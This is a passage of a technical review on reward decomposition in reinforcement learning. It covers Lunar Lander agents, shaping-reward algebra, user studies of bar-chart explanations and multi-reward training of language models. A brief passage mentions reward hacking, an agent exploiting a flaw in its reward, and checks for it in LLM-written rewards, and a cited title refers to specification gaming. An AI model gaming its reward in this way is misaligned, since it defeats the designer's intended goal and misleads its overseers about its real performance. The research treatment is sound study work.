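Their version of the game had eight reward components. The agent earned 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash, with separate fuel penalties for the main engine and the side engines. The other four components were shaping rewards for staying upright, touching the ground with the legs, getting closer to the landing pad and avoiding high speed. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units and computed a value for each of the four actions from the craft's position, velocity, angle, rotation and leg contacts. The drQ and SARSA agents learned to land consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse.

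The agents that landed well chose their actions almost entirely by the shaping rewards. When the drQ agent was near the landing pad and preferred the main engine to doing nothing, speed and distance to the pad dominated the MSX. Juozapaitis and colleagues had expected the risk of a crash to matter most there. They saw the shaping rewards dominate at other points in the flight too. They consider this important for developers to know, because the shaping rewards are only a means to a safe landing.

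The HRA agent crashed, either by flying out of the frame or by toppling over. Before one crash, the RDX showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent ended its flight early to escape further penalties. Given HRA's learning rule, though, the agent may instead have put off firing the engine until it was too late. HRA learns the fuel component as if the craft will never fire an engine again, so a crash would appear to save no fuel. It learns the crash component as if the craft will do everything possible to avoid a crash from the next step on, so one more idle step looks safe.

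HRA's values also contained an error that the total value could easily have hidden. Some components that Juozapaitis and colleagues describe as pure penalties, such as the one for speed, had huge positive values. They traced this to Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks that adapts the size of each correction. Early in training, Adam can push some estimates slightly above zero, and the error can grow because later targets build on those estimates. HRA's rule probably made this worse, because it uses each component's highest estimate in the next state, which favours estimates that are too high.

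### Why the shaping rewards mattered so much

The finding about shaping is puzzling, because one well-known kind of shaping cannot change which action is best. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising it is. The agent then receives the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on their result to guide a simulated cleaning agent without giving it a new goal. Adding up the shaping rewards over a run that ends at step T shows why it works:

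Σ_t γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent is now but not on what it does next. An accurate shaping component therefore has the same value for every action, and its RDX entry is 0. Such shaping can still help the agent early in training, when its forecasts are inaccurate.

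Lunar Lander doesn't follow the exact formula. In the game's public code, *lunar_lander.py*, the potential is −100 times the distance to the pad, −100 times the speed and −100 times the tilt, plus 10 for each leg on the ground. The program pays the new potential minus the old one, without multiplying the new one by γ. Over an endless run, the discounted sum becomes:

Σ_t γ^t [ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t)

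The weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the later potentials, with the nearest counting most. With γ = 0.99, these potentials lie 100 steps ahead on average, or two seconds of flight. The shaping component therefore measures how much better the craft's situation will be, on average, than it is now, and this does depend on the action. Suppose the potential is −60 now, and will average −20 if the craft fires its engine and −35 if it does nothing. The shaping component is then 40 for firing and 25 for doing nothing, a 15-point advantage for firing.

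The code also departs from the formula at the end of an episode. It replaces the last step's reward with the 100 points for landing or crashing, although the file's description calls them an additional reward. This drops the last shaping reward and the last fuel penalty, and the potential never returns to zero. Suppose one craft crashes with a potential of −80, while another comes to rest in the middle of the pad with both legs down and a potential of +20. Before discounting, their final potentials differ by 100 points, as much as the crash penalty. The speed and distance components therefore contain part of the difference between a good landing and a bad one. Putting γ back into the formula would not remove this part.

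The crash and landing entries can also be small without any flaw in the agent. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, and a competent agent that does nothing for one step can usually still land. The risk of a crash is therefore almost the same for both actions, and it nearly cancels in the RDX. A small entry doesn't mean the agent would ignore a real danger of crashing.

MacGlashan and colleagues noticed the same dominance with their influence measure, which estimates how much the action would change without a given component. Over ten training runs in Lunar Lander, the position, angle and speed components kept a large influence, and the researchers suspected that the agent relied too heavily on shaping. They had left the game's total reward unchanged, so the missing γ and the overwritten last step affected their agents too. Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator slightly to expose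 the components, and presumably kept its formulas.

A developer could test whether the shaping does any harm by retraining with the exact formula and comparing the landings, but neither study includes this test. The test would now take less work because MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a ready-made version of the game, separates the shaping reward from the rewards for fuel and for landing or crashing.

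The code also affects how to read the HRA agent's positive values. If Juozapaitis and colleagues kept the public formula, slowing down earns points, so the speed component can correctly be positive. Its later potentials can't be above zero, so its value can't exceed 100 times the current speed, in the code's units. To spot an error in this component, the developer should compare its value with that limit instead of with zero. For fuel and crashes, any positive value is wrong.

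### Faults that developers repaired

MacGlashan and colleagues also used component values to fix faults, one of which was in the inputs to their Lunar Lander agent. Most of the agent's forecasts matched the actual returns, but its forecast for the landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown while the return kept rising. The game gives the bonus only when its physics engine registers that the craft has come to rest, which takes many steps, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth 67 points from 40 steps away and 99 from one step away, but the network had to give the same forecast in both cases.

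The developers added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. To measure its effect, they recorded 2,000 flights by an agent trained without it, then trained two new networks to forecast the landing return, one with the extra input and one without. They tested both networks on the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings. The extra input reduced the root-mean-square error from 5.61 points to 1.05 and raised the correlation between forecast and return from 0.521 to 0.996. The forecasts improved greatly, but the agent already landed well, and it has little left to decide once the craft is standing still on the ground.

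Their second repair dealt with the positive crash forecasts mentioned earlier. The program replaced any positive target with zero:

y_crash = min( 0, r_crash + γQ_crash(s′,a′) )

It also penalised the network during training whenever its crash forecast was positive. The forecasts then stayed negative and were easier to interpret, but the agent landed no better. The problem had been worst when the program stored only 20,000 past steps for training instead of a million. An agent that has learned to land may soon have few crashes left in such a small store. The constraint corrects only the sign, so a forecast of −1 would satisfy it even if a crash were almost certain.

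In the obstacle walk for a two-legged robot, the penalty for falling was holding back learning. Early in training, the agent predicted close to zero reward for forward progress, and the penalty influenced its actions much more than that reward did. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so the agent learns about falling first and may settle for standing still. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 at the start and gradually raised it to 1.

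Over ten trials, weakening the suspected component significantly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 training steps, as expected, which supports the diagnosis. The agent eventually learned a good policy without this repair, so its benefit was to save training time. The schedule's formula, w = tanh(0.0004(t − 100)), is worth checking before reuse. According to the paper, the weight gets close to 1 after a million steps, but with these settings it would pass 0.99 within 7,000.

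MacGlashan and colleagues argue that component values can replace some of the trial and error in designing an agent. They chose familiar tasks to demonstrate the approach and were not trying to improve scores. But they were testing their own tools, as were Juozapaitis and colleagues, and neither group compared its progress with that of developers who had only the total value. The total might have been enough to reveal the missing input. After touchdown, nearly all the remaining reward is the landing bonus, so the total forecast would probably have shown the same flat line. The positive crash forecasts and the balance between falling and moving forward would have been much harder to spot in a total.

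### Robots, cars, water tanks and networks

Developers of more realistic systems have also split their critics, often to make training easier. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives a robot's critic one output for the task and another for grasping, which simplifies learning from noisy observations. The grasp reward uses potential-based shaping. If it follows the shaping formula exactly, an accurate grasp output will be the same for every action in a given state, so it can't explain why the robot chose one action over another.

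*DriveZero* (2026) describes a Xiaomi driving system whose critic has one output per reward term. The system's policy is trained with PPO, which normally uses the critic only during training. This system can also use the critic afterward to help choose actions. It samples several alternatives, simulates each for a few steps, and scores them by the rewards received plus the critic's forecast of later rewards. It replaces the policy's action only if an alternative scores higher by a fixed margin. This search raised the average score on a set of simulated driving tests from 93.01 to 93.57. The critic's separate outputs could help explain these replacements, because their sum helps decide them.

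In process control, Kim and colleagues examined behaviour that could easily have been mistaken for a fault. When the target for one of their water tanks changed, the level at first moved the wrong way. Their system simulated the opposite pattern of control and compared the resulting water levels and rewards. The opposite pattern reduced the problem in the first tank but made it worse in the second, and worsened control overall. The initial movement was a side effect of controlling two tanks that share pumps, so the agent didn't need to be repaired.

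The clearest example of a changed design comes from simulated wireless networks. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) trained teams of agents to adjust how a network encodes video for virtual and augmented reality. The reward combined the share of data packets delivered, the delay and a measure of the data rate. When they separated these components, they found that packet delivery contributed most to good performance, which led them to design agents that work out each component's importance automatically from the gradients of their neural networks. Compared with an existing method that adjusts packet size, their best version reduced packet loss by up to 67.9% and delay by up to 33.3%. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reading the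 components.

### Measuring whether explanations help with repairs

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a direct comparison, which they believe would be the first of its kind. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, an AI coding agent takes the place of the developer. It receives a deliberately broken agent and the tools for one explanation method, such as reward decomposition. It can read the code, run experiments and retrain the agent before submitting a repair. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair restores:

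score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

Each P is an agent's performance on its task. The benchmark subtracts the coding agent's score without an explanation method, so a method gets credit only for what it adds. In another control, the coding agent receives a description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault, but have no results yet. They caution that an explanation useful to a language model may not be useful to a person.

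Some of the planned faults would be hard to tell apart from component values alone. On a small grid, a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1. One fault clips the rewards, another cuts the large treasure to 1.5 points, and a third lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. All three make the large treasure's component too low. If the treasure is six steps away, its value in each case is:

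| Agent | Value of the large treasure |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 9.4 |
| Rewards clipped at 1 | 0.94 |
| Treasure cut to 1.5 points | 1.4 |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.007 |

The component shows the developer which reward to investigate. To find the cause, they would also have to check the rewards the agent received and the discount factor.

Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports a similar problem with automatic checks on rewards written by language models. Removing the check for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, raised the success rate on one task from 71% to 100%. The paper suggests that false alarms had triggered unnecessary changes to the reward. However, removing the check for weak shaping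 lowered the success rate on another task from 93% to 64%. Each figure comes from only three runs.

The shaping finding in Lunar Lander could mislead a developer in the same way. Someone who saw speed and distance dominate every MSX might reduce those rewards, which could make landing harder to learn. The algebra instead suggests restoring the missing γ and returning the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

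## What people without AI training learn from components

A developer who doubts a component value can read the reward code or retrain the agent, but a passenger or customer has only the explanation. Few researchers check whether explanations work for such people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

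In the studies of component values, participants describe how an agent works, predict its next action, or rank its priorities. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. A passenger may know that a car puts safety before speed and still not know whether it will brake for a cyclist 50 metres ahead, because braking also depends on how much danger the car forecasts.

### Describing an agent in a strategy game

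Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. None majored in computer science or had taken a course in AI. They weren't typical of the public, though, since about half studied engineering and 78% had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games.

The researchers built a simple game of this type. A tank in the middle of a map with one object in each quadrant must attack one of these objects. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent controlling the tank learned by decomposed SARSA with six reward components, one for damage and one for destruction for each of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

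Participants followed the agent through 14 decisions. At each one they predicted its target, gave their reasons, and then saw what it did. What else they saw depended on their group:

- The control group (31 people) saw no explanation.
- The maps group (31) saw saliency maps. To make these, the program changed one property of an object, such as its size or health, and measured how far the forecast moved.
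- The bars group (32) saw a bar chart of the component values for all four possible attacks.
- The combined group (30) saw both bars and maps.

At the end, the participants described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies and not allies, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted some for misunderstandings.

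Only the combined group clearly beat the control group. If the explanations made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about one in 200 experiments (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, slightly less than one of the four ideas was worth. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, the people who had seen bars beat those who hadn't (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0858).

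The combined group's lead is hard to attribute to seeing bars and maps together, because this group also had more maps. The maps group saw one set, for the action the agent chose, while the combined group could look at separate maps for each component. The scoring may also have favoured people who saw the bars. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so these people were almost told that the agent maximises its score, an idea worth 25 points. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen bars.

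Bars may have helped people with little gaming experience most. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report correlations between gaming experience and description scores of 0.44 in the control group, 0.31 in the maps group, −0.02 in the bars group and −0.19 in the combined group. Perhaps newcomers learned from the bars what experienced players could work out for themselves. With about 30 people per group, these correlations are too imprecise to establish whether bars helped newcomers more.

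### The flaw that eight people noticed

The agent's forecasts contained an error that a good explanation should expose. The components for damage to friendly forts were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed to attack allies only when it had no other target. The researchers called this "paranoia". It arose because the agent was trained with SARSA, so its forecasts included the random attacks on allies it had made during training.

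All eight participants who noticed the problem had seen bars, which is the experiment's best evidence that bars can reveal a fault to people without AI training. But only 13% of the 62 people who had seen bars noticed it. Under the scoring guide, participants could also get credit for describing only the symptom, which was that the agent expected to meet a map containing nothing but allies. Nobody could have worked out from the bars alone that random moves in training caused the error.

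Maps drew attention to the agent becoming reckless when its tank was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps.

### Predicting the next move

Participants saw the explanations only after each prediction. If they had seen the bars first, they could have picked the action with the highest total. Instead, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier charts, and their predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions. The decisions varied so much in difficulty that some learning may have gone undetected. Still, no group was consistently ahead, and even the control group did best at several decisions.

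At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group were right without help, but at decision 10 everyone in the bars group was wrong. If 32 people guess among four targets, the chance that all of them miss is about 1 in 10,000, so the group must have shared a mistaken idea. The agent had attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Anderson and colleagues think people needed the maps to see how much the tank's own health mattered. A few people in the combined group considered its health, but even that group did no better than guessing.

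The bars were more useful when enemy tanks were on the map. The agent ignored an enemy tank unless it was the only enemy, even when the tank threatened an ally. This is probably because none of the six components covered damage to enemy tanks. At all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, the two groups with bars predicted best. At the hardest of the three, 13 of the 19 people who were right had seen bars, a modest lead given that half of all participants had seen them.

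Many participants explained their choices by saying they had predicted which target would produce the tallest bars in the next chart, then chosen that target. People in the bars group did this 3.5 times on average over the 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 in the maps group. They also referred to what was on the game map less often than the control group did, 9.1 times against 11.6. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the charts took up time participants would otherwise have spent looking at the game.

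### The effort that bars demand

The combined group had 24 bars to read, each with five saliency maps. Its members ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the combined group predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At decision 6, one person in the control group correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. Someone in the combined group considered the tank's own health, then which objects were enemies, then each enemy's health, and chose the wrong one.

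Participants also rated mental demand, time pressure and other burdens on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with 21-point scales. People who saw bars, with or without maps, reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand than the maps group (p = 0.007). The group that saw both reported more time pressure than Anderson and colleagues estimated it would if bars and maps had each added their own burden to that of the game (p = 0.015), though the group's extra maps may account for some of the difference. The researchers recommend showing explanations on request, so that people who find a decision obvious don't have to read them.

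### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked people to work out an agent's priorities. After screening, they had 127 online participants for a motorway simulation and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The agents within each game differed only in their rewards. For example, one car earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-most lane. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one had higher priority for the agent, or that both had equal priority.

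Each participant saw a few moments from an agent's runs. For half the groups, a method called HIGHLIGHTS picked the moments when the choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap between Q-values. The other groups saw random moments. Half the groups watched short videos without bars, and half saw still images with bars.

| Change to the explanation | Motorway | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Adding bars to random moments | Better (p = 0.014) | Better (p < 0.001) |
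| Adding bars to important moments | Better (p = 0.018) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Important moments instead of random ones, without bars | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Important moments instead of random ones, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Bars helped in both games, even though the people who saw them had no videos. The choice of moments mattered less. Showing important moments instead of random ones may have helped with agents whose priorities were close together, such as the car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For that car, participants with bars were right 55% of the time with important moments and 44% with random ones, but the margins of error overlap widely.

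*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a rival method that explains agents with game images altered so that the agent would choose a different action. It reports that participants shown these images earned 50% of the possible points for understanding the agents, compared with 60% for reward decomposition and 37% in another study. The agents and questions differed between the studies, so the ranking is only suggestive.

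### Reading the answer off the chart

Bars have an advantage in this task because a participant who sees that the bar for normal pills is the tallest can answer "normal pills" without understanding anything else about the agent. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

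In Ms. Pac-Man, the correct answers were even closer to what the charts showed. The reward settings didn't directly determine the agents' priorities, because the maze holds far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts. So the researchers determined the correct answers by watching the agents play and inspecting their Q-values, which were the same values the bars displayed. The motorway result is better evidence because its correct answers came from the reward settings, although the statistical case for the bars was weaker there.

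The question of what an agent "cares about more" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the points for a single event, the total the agent expects, or the component that determines its choices. The component with the tallest bar may not affect the choice, because its bar may be just as tall for every action. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study couldn't have checked whether this was so, because they saw bars only for the action the agent chose.

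For the agent trained to hunt ghosts, the published rewards and weights made the first ghost worth 2,000 times as much as a normal pill, but the forecasts for the two components were nearly the same size. Someone who answered that the agent cared about both equally would have read the chart sensibly but been marked wrong. Among participants shown bars, 31% of those who saw important moments and 20% of those who saw random ones recognised ghosts as the higher priority, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

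A ranking task can also miss errors in the forecasts, including the kind that HRA, the learning rule used here, can produce.

### Bars together with videos

A bar chart shows what an agent expects but not what happens next. Amitai and colleagues tested whether their videos, which show where a car would have gone after its second-best action, make up for this. They used three of the same kinds of cars and asked similar questions about priorities. In one study, 115 people each saw a single kind of explanation. In the other, 49 people saw all three kinds that explain individual decisions. The share of correct answers was:

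| Explanation | 115 people, one kind each | 49 people, three kinds each |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the car's own driving | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of both outcomes, with bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than bars or outcome videos alone (p < 0.001 in both studies). Bars and outcome videos didn't differ significantly from each other. In the smaller study the combination always came last, so practice may have helped, but the larger study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result.

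The scores for bars alone are less impressive when compared with guessing. Someone guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 45% beats chance only if "both the same" was a third option, as it was for Septon and colleagues.

People who saw only bars got the component values for the action the car took, while people who saw both bars and videos also got the values for the alternative, which let them compare the two actions as in an RDX. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second set of bars rather than the videos. A group that saw both sets of bars but no videos could have separated the two effects.

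More information helped these participants, whereas it overwhelmed some of those in the strategy game, probably in part because there was less to take in. With three components and two actions, the combined chart had six bars beside one video, compared with 24 bars with five maps each in the strategy game. The choice of moments also mattered. When the study was repeated with randomly chosen moments, participants did worse than chance on uninformative moments if they saw only bars or only outcome videos. They still did better with both.

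### Forecasts without names

In a 2025 experiment, Towers and colleagues showed people expected rewards without component names. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with its own goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent had.

One explanation was a chart and a short text showing how much reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. With it, people identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of this small advantage came from the agent trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, which made its charts easy to recognize, and people identified it 50.5% of the time. The average for the other three goals was about 30%. People did much better (53.0%) with a video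 of the agent in a similar situation during training. With a saliency map (22.5%) or a plain statement of the next action (28.7%), their results were close to guessing.

The experiment didn't test reward decomposition, because its charts split the reward only by time. But comparing it with the ranking studies suggests that lay people learn a great deal from component names. They learned little about an agent's goal from the amounts and timings of rewards, while a tall bar labelled "blue ghosts" would have made the goal clear at once. Accurate names are therefore especially important for these users, who can't check a label against the reward code.

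### Confidence and satisfaction

People's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how much they had learned from it. In the motorway task, Septon and colleagues found no differences in confidence or satisfaction between the groups, although the groups that saw bars gave more correct answers. In Ms. Pac-Man, satisfaction was lowest for videos of random moments, at 4.93 out of 7. The other three explanations all scored between 5.34 and 5.39, although the two with bars led to clearly better answers.

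Amitai and colleagues found no significant differences in confidence or satisfaction either. In their larger study, plain videos of the car's driving received the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but produced the fewest correct answers. In the smaller study, 53% of participants ranked the combination of bars and outcome videos last, although they had done best with it, and one called it "too confusing". The videos alone ranked first for 57%, although they produced the lowest score of the three.

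In the goal experiment, participants rated their confidence in every answer. With the reward charts, which they found the hardest of the four explanations to use, 37% of confident or very confident answers were right, compared with 35% of unconfident or very unconfident ones. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the training videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the statement of the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and only 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

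A company that chose explanations by customer ratings could therefore end up with the less informative ones. These might also give customers false confidence, which is worse than no explanation if people rely on it to decide when to take over from a self-driving car.

### Tests that require reasoning

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, since ratings vary with how questions are worded and who answers them. Of the tests they compare, predicting the agent's next action is easy to score, but it can't be used to evaluate explanations that reveal the action, and a single action explains little in a task that takes thousands. Identifying the agent's goal looks further ahead, but can't be used with explanations that state the goal. Predicting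 the next subgoal falls between the two, though researchers have no agreed way to decide what the subgoal is. The time people take is easy to record but very noisy.

They also propose asking what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. None of the bar-chart studies described here used this test, though it would suit component values well. For example, a tester could ask which route the delivery robot would choose if there were no carts on the short one. People can't answer this from the two totals alone, but someone who also sees the collision values can work out that the robot would switch to the short route. Reading off the tallest bar wouldn't be enough.

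An explanation that helps people on one test may not help them in practice. In *GANterfactual-RL*, the altered images helped participants understand the agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a given job. A buyer comparing two delivery robots faces the same kind of choice, so a high score for ranking an agent's priorities would be weak evidence that reward bars would help the buyer choose.

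## Language models trained on several rewards

A language model writes an answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state and each new token as an action. The reward usually arrives when the answer is complete, and it is often a sum. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write Python programs with seven reward components:

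| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Follows the required format | 0.05 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Resembles a reference solution in structure | 0.30 |
| Passes every test and runs faster than the reference | 0.20 |

This reward already has named parts, so nobody has to split it afterwards, as Kim and colleagues split the reward for the water tanks. Its parts can also trade off against each other. The structure score ignores names and constants, so a copy of the reference solution with one wrong constant can fail the tests and still earn 0.70, while a correct program with an entirely different structure and no gain in speed earns 1.00. A developer might well want to know which of these rewards led the model to write a particular line of code.

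### Records, scores and forecasts

A *training record* lists the reward each answer received from each component. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Under one training method, the correctness reward rose as high as under their own method, but separate reward curves made it obvious that the format reward never improved. The finished model used the required format 0% of the time.

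A *reward model* is a network that scores finished answers, and some reward models give a named score for each quality, such as honesty. *Component values* are forecasts by a critic. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that developers keep the reward model fixed during training but must continually update the critic, because the critic estimates the reward that the current language model will earn.

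The explanations described in earlier sections would require component values. Suppose a chatbot is answering a question about a drug and can continue with a dose or with advice to see a doctor. In this example, the invented forecasts are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety if it gives the dose, and 0.5 and 0.7 if it gives the advice. The RDX for the advice over the dose is therefore −0.3 for helpfulness and +0.4 for safety. A critic that estimates only state values is enough to compute this, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. If all reward comes at the end and is not discounted, the Q-value of a token is the value of the text with that token added.

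### Training without a critic

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares their total rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

A_i is the *advantage* of answer i, a different quantity from the advantages in an MSX. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO computes the baseline from the other answers instead of using a critic to predict it, so it produces no component values to inspect.

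Here is a group of four answers, scored on correctness and format:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Answer A is right but badly formatted, and answer B is wrong but well formatted, yet both get an advantage of 0. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that, with the other answers held fixed, an answer's advantage depends on its rewards only through their weighted sum. The tie may not be a mistake, since the designer gave the two components equal weight, but the advantage doesn't show what each answer got right.

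The program could preserve that information at almost no cost. All the components share one divisor, so the advantage splits exactly:

A_i = Σ_c (R_{c,i} − mean(R_c)) / std(R)

Answer A gets +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for format, and B gets the reverse. The program computes these parts after the model writes the answers, and they depend on the other answers in the group, so they can explain how training treated an answer but not why the model wrote it.

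They also depend on how the rewards vary together. Hu and colleagues point out that the variance of the total is the sum of all the components' variances and covariances. In the table, correctness and format are uncorrelated. If two answers had succeeded at both and two at neither, the total's standard deviation would rise from 0.71 to 1, and C's advantage would fall from 1.41 to 1 even though C's rewards were unchanged. A component with a large range can dominate the standard deviation, so Hu and colleagues replace the covariances with correlations. With this change, their largest coding model passed every test on 24.1% of problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO.

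### A separate advantage for each reward

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, divides each component by its own standard deviation, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across a larger batch. In the four-answer group, the sums before rescaling are 0, 0, 2 and −2, so A and B still tie. Liu and colleagues give a similar case in which three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another. With equal weights, the two parts cancel for every answer, although they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

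The tie breaks if D is well formatted instead of badly formatted. Three of the four answers then have the right format, so a badly formatted answer is penalised more. A's advantage is 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, and B's is −1 + 0.58 = −0.42. GDPO now ranks B, the wrong answer, above A, the right one. Normalising the rewards separately changes the balance between them, sometimes in a direction the designer would not want.

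Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, has often helped in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, but 92% of its answers were too long. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) uses the same kind of normalisation because the format reward can reach its maximum early and outweigh the accuracy reward. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) applies GDPO to seven rewards.

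Liu and colleagues also found that a reward's weight can be a poor guide to its effect. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers were too long, because staying short was much easier than being correct. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, a larger model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The changed length reward measures whether an answer is both short and correct, so labeling it "length" in a chart would be misleading.

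Other methods also apply each reward to a different part of the text. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a solution to a problem, followed by a confidence estimate. The correctness reward applies only to the solution's tokens, and the calibration reward applies only to the confidence estimate's tokens. The calibration reward is −(q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

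Confidence reports are hard to compare fairly because each follows a different solution. Suppose two correct solutions come with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.8 and 0.2. The scores are −0.01, −0.16, −0.64 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.21. The report of 0.6 scores above this mean, so training would reinforce it, even though the solution was correct and the model should have been more confident. Pavlenko and colleagues compare it only with reports on correct solutions, whose mean score is −0.085, so training discourages it. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) similarly keeps separate advantages for describing an image and for answering the question about it.

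### A theorem about splitting rewards

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, ask how much reward a model loses if GRPO normalises each component separately. They study models that work with images and text and can call tools. With K components, weights w_c and G answers per group, they state the bound

loss ≤ [K(K − 1)/2G] Σ w_c w_d |Cov(R_c, R_d)| + [(K − 1)/G] σ²

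where the sum runs over pairs of components, and σ² measures how far the separately normalised advantages differ from the joint one. They assume that the training objective changes smoothly, the noise in its gradient is bounded, tool calls nest only to a limited depth, and every component lies between 0 and 1. According to the bound, splitting costs little when the components are few, the groups are large and the covariances are close to zero. Adams and colleagues argue that format and accuracy usually meet the last condition, because a well-formatted answer can be right or wrong.

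They tested this in a simulated task while varying the components' *alignment*, which is the sum of the weighted covariances divided by the variance of the total reward. Separate normalisation achieved 83% of the joint score at an alignment of −0.5, 94% at 0 and 99.8% at 0.9. It is plausible that splitting does most harm when rewards conflict, but the theorem is weak support for it:

- The bound grows with the size of the covariance, whether positive or negative, while the measured loss shrinks as positive alignment increases.
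- An alignment of 0.9 is impossible under their definition. The variance of the total contains every covariance twice, so alignment can't exceed 0.5.
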